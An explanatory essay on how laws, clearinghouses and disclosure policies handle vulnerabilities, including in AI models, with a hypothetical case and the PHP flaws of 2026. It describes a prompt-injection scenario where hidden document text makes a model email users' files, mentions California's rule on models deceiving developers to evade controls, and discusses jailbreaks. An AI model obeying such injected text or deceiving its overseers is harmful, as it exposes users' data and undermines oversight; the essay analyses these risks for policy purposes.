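The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must report these incidents to a national authority. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. But the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, so the reporting duty will cover few systems before those dates.

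Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how many days this allows. Providers must report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

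California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
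- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these applies even if no harm has occurred, which is unusual among the AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes much the same approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

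### China's vulnerability rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, are the broadest of these laws because a company that knows of a vulnerability must report it. The maker of a product must inform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If the vulnerability is in another company's component, the maker must tell that company immediately. When users have to install an update, the maker must also promptly tell those who may be affected how to fix the problem. The rules expressly count downstream manufacturers as users.

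Under the rules, finders also generally may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore report a flaw to an American model company, but probably not to CERT/CC or to an American integrator that uses the model.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
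|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU CRA: exploited vulnerability | Evidence that an attacker has used it | Manufacturer | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. No fixed time for users | 11 September 2026 |
| EU CRA: severe incident | Actual or possible serious effect on the product's security | Manufacturer | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notice. No fixed time for users | 11 September 2026 |
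| EU CRA: faulty component | Manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component | Manufacturer of the finished product | Component's maker or maintainer | No fixed time | 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
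| EU AI Act and code: systemic-risk models | Serious incident involving the model | Model provider | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; otherwise 15 | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
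| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| China's vulnerability rules | Company learns of a vulnerability in its product | Product maker | Ministry; component maker; affected users, including downstream firms | 2 days for the ministry; immediately for the component maker; promptly for users | 1 September 2021 |

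### One flaw under these laws

In a hypothetical case set in February 2027, the office company sells a desktop program in the EU and the United States. The program's writing assistant contains a model that runs on the customer's computer. A large American model company trained it and published the weights for anyone to download. We assume that the free release is outside the CRA, but that the model is powerful enough to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules and the two state laws. The office company makes its security decisions in Dublin, so it reports to the Irish CSIRT.

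A researcher discovers that hidden text in a document makes an AI model email the user's files to a stranger. Other companies have built the model into their products, including a rival that sells an email program and a start-up that has trained its own version for law firms.

| Day | What happens | Notice required by law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher tells the office company | None |
| 10 | A customer's logs convince the company that attackers are using the flaw | The company must tell affected users, with no fixed deadline |
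| 11 | 24 hours have passed | Early warning to the Irish CSIRT and ENISA |
| 13 | 72 hours have passed | Fuller notice to the same bodies |
| 20 | The company issues an update that stops the assistant from sending email | None, but the 14 days for the final report begin |
| 24 | The model company learns from the news that attackers stole a hospital's patient records this way | None yet |
| 34 | 14 days have passed since the update | Office company's final report |
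| 39 | 15 days have passed since the model company learned of the theft | Model company's first report to the AI Office, if the theft is a serious incident and the company follows the code |

The entry for day 39 is uncertain because the theft harmed nobody physically. The theft would probably have to qualify as a violation of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, here the patients' privacy. The hospital must also report the data breach under the EU's data protection law, normally within 72 hours, but that report goes to a privacy regulator.

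Neither California's nor New York's AI law requires a report of this attack, because nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model was following an attacker's instructions, not deceiving its developer. The same would be true if the attack had affected only American customers.

For the first ten days, no law in this example requires the office company to tell anyone. Even after that, it has no duty to tell the model company, the rival, the start-up or the website that hosts the weights. The model company, the only one able to retrain the model, learns of the flaw from the news two weeks after the attacks come to light. If it then sends a report to the AI Office, it still has no duty to warn the companies that use its weights.

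The same events in February 2028 would go somewhat better. The office company would have to tell the model company soon after day 0, once it had identified the vulnerability in the model. The rival would still depend on somebody's goodwill to hear of the flaw. Even if it did hear, the Commission's guidance on third-party components would require it to notify the authorities only once an attacker had used the flaw against its own product.

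If the office company also sold the program in China, it would have to tell the Chinese ministry by day 2, nine days before the early warning to the Irish CSIRT was due. It would also have to immediately tell the model company, the only company that can retrain the model. But the Chinese government would then have details of an unfixed flaw in a program used around the world.

### The OECD's common framework

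The laws also make it hard to recognise the same problem in different countries. In the example, the Irish CSIRT has a report on an office program, while the AI Office may have one on a model. The reports use different legal categories and neither necessarily names the other product, so an official who reads one might not realise that the other concerns the same flaw.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025 to make incident reports comparable. Its items fall into eight groups: basic details of the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, the system's task and output, and anything else. Most items are optional, and a government can add its own.

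The framework covers more than the laws do, because it includes hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents. The researcher's discovery on day 0 could be reported as a hazard, ten days before European law requires anything. Reports also do not have to come from the company responsible. The OECD already runs a monitor that collects incidents from news articles.

If the Irish and European authorities both used the OECD's items on the model, software could match their reports and show that they involved the same weights. Over several years, the same data could show whether some kinds of model or use cause more harm than others. A statute cannot easily do this, because its definitions apply only within its jurisdiction and usually exclude anything below its threshold for harm.

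But the OECD's framework has no legal force and does not require anyone to contact the affected companies. It is more useful for learning from incidents afterwards than for warning the rival or the start-up in time.

### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse without a duty

The US federal government chose a voluntary system. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, verify reported vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. It was a response to the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI and mainly concerns ordinary software, but it could also handle a vulnerability in AI software such as the model-serving library.

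The Treasury, the Department of War and CISA take part in Gold Eagle with open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House did not name these organisations or operators, but Anthropic was expected to be one of the companies involved, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury's public statements suggested an early focus on banks, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Nobody has to report to Gold Eagle, and it does not order companies to fix anything.

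Reports originally went through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. On 17 September, CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, which CISA hosts and manages itself. According to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026), the new system has clearer report fields and automates part of publishing advisories. It also moves the records of unfixed vulnerabilities from a university to a government agency.

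A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts what they expected of Gold Eagle, and most were sceptical. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for a new system. Stamos pointed out that Congress had given the job to CISA, and wanted the government to restore that agency's staff and its relationships with industry. Moussouris thought the Treasury lacked both experience of coordination and the trust that researchers and vendors had built with CERT/CC over decades.

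They also doubted that the government had provided enough staff. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts and that, without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expected most finders to keep contacting the vendor or maintainer first, and saw the clearinghouse as a place to go when a flaw needs national coordination. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had each just started a project that overlapped with Gold Eagle.

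Moussouris points out that a voluntary clearinghouse can prevent duplicate work only among those who join it. She also doubts that a central body can set priorities for everyone, because a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to patch in a different order.

Companies may have good reasons not to share vulnerabilities. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. K&L Gates said in July that the main US legal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. The EU deals with this problem more directly, since under the CRA notifying alone does not increase a company's liability.

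Even so, Gold Eagle's design includes a coordinator that contacts other companies, which the reporting laws mostly lack. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle would have real value if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Lorenc also thinks government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. In the invented case, a coordinator could have told the rival and the start-up about the flaw by day 11 if it had known that they used the model. Combining a legal duty to report with a coordinator might work better than either alone.

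### Whether a report reaches the companies that need it

Critics can fairly object that most of these duties begin too late and send reports to the wrong recipient. The CRA's duty to notify begins with an attack or a severe incident, and the duties in the AI laws mostly begin with serious harm. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to prevent these events. A regulator that receives a report can open an investigation or warn the public, but it cannot retrain the model or change the rival's email program.

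A late trigger does keep the number of reports manageable. If each of Anthropic's thousands of findings had required a notice to several governments within a day, the authorities would have struggled to find the urgent ones. A company can still report an unexploited vulnerability to a CSIRT voluntarily, and the CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first.

European CSIRTs can also help coordinate disclosure. Under the CRA, notices go to the CSIRTs that EU countries have appointed as coordinators for vulnerability disclosure. Their tasks under an earlier EU directive include finding and contacting the companies concerned, and negotiating disclosure dates when a vulnerability affects several of them. The Irish CSIRT could therefore write to the model company on day 11. This is probably the best argument for the European system. However, it depends on the CSIRT's staff noticing that the flaw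 is in the model, and the early warning does not have to include that information.

From December 2027, the CRA will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. This would help with the many AI vendors that have no disclosure policy. Once a fix is available, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the vulnerability, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. The rival could then at least read about the flaw, though attackers could read about it too.

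The upstream duty is more useful to other vendors than any of the reports to regulators. The law could extend it by requiring a model provider that learns of a serious flaw to warn the integrators it knows about. For a hosted model, the provider could write to its paying customers. For downloaded weights, it could at best contact the sites that host them and publish a notice. China already has a rule of this kind for network products. That rule does not depend on the report to the ministry, so another country could adopt it without requiring the report.

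### Governments as keepers of unfixed flaws

The other main objection is that governments cannot always keep the reports secure. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the European platform as a continuously updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses, and an extraordinary target for attackers. Moussouris makes the same criticism of Gold Eagle, because an attacker who broke into it would not need to break into a thousand separate organisations. The concern is realistic, given that CISA's own cloud access keys sat in a public code repository for six months, as Moussouris points out.

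A government may also use the flaws itself. The US National Security Agency found a weakness in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own operations instead of reporting it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. No reporting law was involved, but the case shows that a government may exploit the flaws it knows about and may fail to keep them secret.

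China's rules have attracted the most suspicion. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how vulnerability reports could pass from the ministry to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown vulnerabilities. This evidence is circumstantial, because the attacks could have increased for other reasons. Companies still have good reason to comply. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe vulnerability in Log4j, software used by millions of programs. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not reported the vulnerability to it promptly.

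The CRA's reporting rules are designed to reduce these risks. The early warning requires little more than the fact that attackers are exploiting a product and where in the EU it is available. The 72-hour notice requires only general information about the vulnerability and the exploit, and the more detailed report is not due until a fix or mitigation exists. ENISA must restrict information about unfixed vulnerabilities to those who need it, and a CSIRT can hold back a notice while the parties coordinate disclosure. At least one attacker already knows about any exploited vulnerability, so leaking it would do less harm than leaking one that nobody has exploited, though many more attackers could then use it.

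These limits protect better against leaks than against misuse. The CRA's reporting articles do not expressly forbid intelligence services from using what a CSIRT passes on. In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts called for such a ban in an open letter. They also wanted the reporting deadline to run from when a fix became available, so that governments would hold information about fewer unfixed flaws. This later deadline would have made the stored reports safer, but authorities would often have learned of an attack too late to warn anyone while it was under way.

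## The case for deadlines and early notice set by the finder

In most countries, whoever discovers a flaw can decide when to publish it, regardless of what the vendor must report to the authorities. Some people therefore want the finder to set the schedule for disclosure. The finder announces in advance how long it will keep flaws private and whom it may warn early, then applies that policy to every vendor. A vendor that ignores a report knows that the flaw will become public anyway, so nobody has to fine it or persuade it to act.

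Such policies matter more now that AI companies are finding large numbers of flaws in other firms' software. Anthropic has reported thousands of findings itself, and about 50 partners had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May 2026, according to Luta Security. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

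### The deadlines in force

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, made the 90-day deadline well known. The table compares its 2021 policy with three others.

| Policy | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero (2021) | 90 days; if a patch arrives in time, details follow 30 days after it | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready |
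| Linux distributors' private list | 14 days at most | No longer embargoes |
| OpenAI (2025) | No fixed deadline; OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent | OpenAI may publish without consent, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor does not act |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days; full details 45 days after a patch | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others; full details 30 days after a patch | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; a negotiated date if the fix is slow by nature |

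The companies and volunteer projects that package Linux prepare their updates on a private mailing list, the distributors' list, which has a 14-day limit. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) cites this limit in a discussion among open-source maintainers. The limit is much less strict than it looks, because a finder normally goes first to the project that wrote the code and the 14 days cover only the last stage before publication.

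OpenAI announced its policy in June 2025, expecting coordinated disclosure to become a necessary practice as AI systems improved (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the company a lot of discretion. It may publish without the vendor's consent if it cannot reach the vendor, if the vendor has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also tell CISA or a response team in another country without the vendor's consent. This flexibility lets OpenAI give a small project the time it needs. But because the policy sets no fixed deadline, vendors have no date to plan around, and a vendor in no hurry has less reason to start on a fix.

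Anthropic's rules are more predictable. A vendor knows the deadline from the start. If it does not reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator halfway to the new deadline for a serious flaw.

It is less clear how firmly Anthropic will enforce its deadlines. In November 2026 it still had unpublished reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that were more than 90 days old, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic has not said which deadline those findings follow. The exclusion could cover many findings, since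 more than half of those Anthropic had reported by early November went out without review by an outside firm.

Anthropic chose shorter deadlines because it thinks other finders are increasingly likely to discover the same flaw. That is a good reason to hurry, but it also weakens the finder's claim to set the pace, which rests on knowing something others do not. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He says maintainers owed finders a quick response because finders offered rare insight and kept it confidential. He thinks the insight and the confidentiality are both worth much less now that maintainers and attackers can run capable models, and that maintainers should focus on sorting real flaws from false ones and repairing them quickly.

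This probably goes too far for flaws that are expensive to find. Dahlman distinguishes a bug found with a small model on a home computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Secrecy still protects users from attackers who cannot spend that much. But the flaws in OpenAI's Linux run cost only $1,270 each to find, so many criminals could have found them if they had access to a similar model.

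### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is an open-source programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). In October 2026 its developers patched two flaws that could let an attacker without an account run commands on a web server. In one, a request that hit the memory limit at certain points left half-finished data that PHP could later use as if it were complete. In the other, a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

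The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay in fixing the memory-limit problem. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a structural failure.

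On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP. Calif was auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model as part of a programme to help open-source maintainers, which OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) had announced in June. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The Foundation made the repair its top security priority, and people worked through weekends to finish it. They planned to release the patches on 22 October, 72 days after the first report.

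Anthropic's new policy would have given PHP's developers only until 10 September unless they had negotiated more time, while the old 90 days would have been enough. But the developers had known of the problem since 2024, with no deadline, and had not fixed it. Proof of a working attack and money to pay people full time seem to have finally got them to act.

The plan broke down two days before the release, on the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online. PHP brought the release forward by a day while distributors were still preparing their packages. Moussouris (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating the attack. The next morning, more than six hours before the planned release, Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, published ready-to-run copies of PHP containing the fix, which it had received under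 embargo as a distributor.

Lorenc said he shipped early because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation objected that Chainguard had broken the embargo on its own, and said it knew of no public working exploit. The day after the release, Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports of attacks did not hold up. But according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches.

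The Foundation and Amazon could both be right, because an attacker can use an exploit that nobody has published. Under the Vultron protocol, either a public exploit or an observed attack is a reason to end an embargo. So if Lorenc had good evidence of an attack, he had a reasonable case for releasing the fix sooner, but a weaker case for releasing it alone. Chainguard's customers got their fix early, but anyone could then compare the new copies with the old ones and work out how to attack everybody else. Lorenc stood by the decision but later apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers.

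The repair was also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that two days after the October patches, someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw, which PHP was preparing to fix in November. The November updates fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October repair had left partly open (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

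### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used its experience with PHP to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for example, while a hosting company tests a mitigation.
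3. The responders bring in governments. In the PHP case they contacted CISA, the White House's AI task force and its cybersecurity office, and partners in other countries.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

OpenAI proposes three tests for early access: whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same tests, and each recipient should get only what its job requires. A firm that watches for attacks may need only the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while a company testing a fix may need a working exploit.

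The maintainers make the final decision on early access, so the finder has less power under this plan than under Anthropic's deadlines. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its 21 October post, also titled *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI led the coalition that responded to the PHP flaws, and PHP's maintainers led the repairs and the release. Partners such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before disclosure.

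The plan would work fairly well for the invented model-serving library. The cloud host could block malformed messages for many customers, so the volunteers would probably notify it in the second stage and describe those messages. The model company would also have a good claim to early notice because it needs time to repair its altered copy. It would need the volunteers' patch and perhaps an exploit to test its own patch. The office company protects fewer people and might not hear until the fourth stage. But the volunteers could choose only among firms they had heard of, and OpenAI's tests wouldn't help them discover that the office company runs the library.

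The timetable can change if attackers exploit the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch exposes the flaw, or if slow repairs increase the danger to users. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. Lorenc says his team used an AI model to find the PHP flaws in one night after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice omits technical details and is meant to help downstream firms prepare for the patch, but discoveries as fast as the one Lorenc describes make it riskier than it once seemed.

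OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last, how to balance wide notice against the risk of leaks, and how to protect old versions that no longer get updates. It also asks whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to break into and patch their own systems when they have lost administrative access.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

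A finder can also tell a government before anyone else. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

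These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no vendor can patch them. Users have to replace the affected algorithms with post-quantum ones, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their affected algorithms in the first half of 2027, so a 30-day deadline would make little sense. Anthropic's exception for changes to technical standards is the closest fit, but it is written for cases where there is a vendor to negotiate with.

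The public learned of the weaknesses in a confusing order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November, a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said was not practical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call. The same day, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week.

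Neither the companies nor the government had said which algorithms were affected, or whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Without these details, people's speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The joint statement came three days after the NSA's warning and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published.

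Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because attackers could use them long before most organisations had changed their systems. It is harder to say whether the companies should have named the algorithms. A name would help a hospital decide which systems to replace first, but it would also tell other researchers where to look, and the companies note that laboratories outside America are doing such research too. They could at least have said earlier that the threat was not immediate and that the two discoveries were unrelated, since neither fact would have helped an attacker.

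The US government also got a head start over everyone else who relies on the same cryptography. The companies could argue that the government had the technical staff to judge the findings and the authority to call for a change. But banks in Brazil or hospitals in Kenya had no say in what the two companies and the US government chose to disclose.

### The burden on maintainers

Short deadlines are hardest on projects with few paid staff. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP, and that one of them reads every report and tries to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

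Some maintainers have considered giving up on embargoes. In the discussion that Dahlman joined, Jeremy Stanley described an almost unending flood of AI-assisted reports. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Dahlman replied that this would not reduce the work or produce fixes sooner, and that it would add interruptions because every public flaw would need immediate attention. AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them, and Dahlman wants any change to embargo periods to take that into account.

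Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, has a similar concern. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed at which AI finds flaws and writes exploits should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat has an interest in this because it needs time to prepare updates, but its customers also benefit from that time.

AI companies answer that they do some of the maintainers' work for them. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic includes a patch or mitigation in its reports where possible, and agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models.

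Agreeing on a pace is probably the most useful of these measures. If the Linux developers received all 948 of OpenAI's findings at once with a 30-day deadline, they would have to review about 32 patches a day. PHP's main problem was choosing among repairs that might each break other people's programs, and better reports would not have solved it. The PHP Foundation says several people could not have worked on the repair full time without its funding. A finder that wants a fix in 30 days may need to help pay for it.

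### Whose customers get protected first

Early notice is valuable to a business. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026), a pseudonymous security professional at Semgrep, says the software security company received advance notice of a serious vulnerability in November 2026. Semgrep used the time to add protections to its product and prepare messages to customers before the embargo ended. Another security company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue criticises that company's behaviour, but the account also shows that a competitor without advance notice would have missed the chance to prepare.

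Large firms will find OpenAI's three tests easier to pass, even though size is not a criterion. A cloud company can show that it protects millions of people and has a secure way to receive secrets. A regional hosting firm may need just as much time to prepare but have trouble proving either.

The best argument for giving large firms early access is that they can protect people who never hear of the flaw. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it can add one rule that blocks attacks on sites whose owners have not yet installed a patch. The rule does not protect sites that use another provider, and Krazit reports that many sites went offline as a precaution before the PHP patches came out. OpenAI and the maintainers could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing a list after each case of who had early notice and why.

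The finder also learns of the flaw before anyone else. When OpenAI prepares to report a flaw in another company's software, its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses that software and alerts its own staff if it does. This is sensible, but it lets the finder protect itself while its competitors are still exposed.

### Finders that compete with the vendor

A finder's deadline can also hurt a rival. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release its patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google could answer that it gave every vendor the same 90 days, but Microsoft's customers would have been safer if Google had waited. The next month Google added the 14-day extension for patches that are nearly ready.

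AI companies could face this problem often, because they sell competing models and coding tools and also use much of the same software. Suppose Anthropic finds a serious flaw in a coding tool from OpenAI. If Anthropic publishes after 30 days, OpenAI may suspect a commercial motive. If Anthropic allows more time, smaller vendors may ask why they did not get the same. A fixed deadline is still the better protection, because outsiders can check whether Anthropic followed it. They would find it much harder to check whether OpenAI treated another vendor fairly under a policy with no dates, especially one that lets OpenAI publish to protect its own security or property.

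Even with fixed deadlines, the finder still decides whose products to examine, how severe a flaw is, and whether a slow fix deserves an exception. Under Anthropic's policy, a high severity rating shortens the deadline from 45 days to 30. When the vendor is a direct competitor, the finder could let CERT/CC rate the severity and decide on exceptions, though this would take somewhat longer.

### Flaws in software and flaws in models

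These policies deal mainly with software. OpenAI's outbound policy covers software from other companies and open-source projects, and its five stages apply to critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic's announcement of its new deadlines also discusses bugs that vendors and maintainers can patch. The Linux list is for distributors of an operating system. Most of these policies would cover the faulty message handling in the model-serving library, because the library is ordinary software even though it runs an AI model.

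Deadlines do not suit jailbreaks nearly as well. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers for its own products excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage rules, and the company asks people to report these through separate channels. If Anthropic found a prompt that made both its own models and OpenAI's give instructions for making poison, Anthropic's 30-day deadline would not clearly apply. Anthropic would have to decide for itself when to tell OpenAI, whether to warn companies that build on either provider's models, and whether to ever publish the prompt.

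## Who has to be told

When a flaw concerns several firms, the finder can report it to the vendor whose product showed the problem, to every firm that seems affected, or to a central body that passes the report on. The four views disagree about which is best. Supporters of the existing system start with that vendor and bring in CERT/CC if other vendors share the problem. Supporters of a scheme built for AI want every affected firm told, preferably through a coordination centre. Under the reporting laws, most notices go to an authority, although some laws also require a manufacturer to tell the maker of a faulty component. Finders who set their own deadlines generally choose the recipients themselves, sometimes with the maintainers.

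A finder who tells only the nearest vendor depends on it to recognise that the fault is in someone else's component and pass the report on. If each firm does this four times in five, a report that has to go through three firms reaches the fourth only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The finder can avoid this by writing to every firm, but has to know who they all are. A central body may know more of them, but it adds a step and can become a bottleneck.

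### Whether the nearest vendor accepts reports

A finder can report a flaw to the nearest vendor only if that vendor has a channel for reports. Piao and colleagues looked for one at 264 AI vendors, which they took from nine product categories in lists by Gartner, a market research company. They searched the main bug-bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, where websites list a contact for security reports. They then checked the companies' own sites.

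The researchers found no channel at 96 companies, the 36% mentioned earlier. About a quarter of these published some security information, so 27% of all the vendors had neither a channel nor any such information. Another 40% of vendors pay for valid reports, and 16% have a disclosure policy but do not pay. The remaining 21 companies offer little more than an email address.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mention AI in their policies. Piao and colleagues read these policies closely and counted how often they accept or exclude each kind of flaw. The table shows some of the results.

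| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be private | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

These percentages come from small counts. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaking, for example, represents three acceptances out of 11 mentions. Vendors exclude some flaws because they consider the behaviour normal, cannot reproduce it reliably or see no security harm. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, keep AI issues out of their main programme but accept them through a separate form or address.

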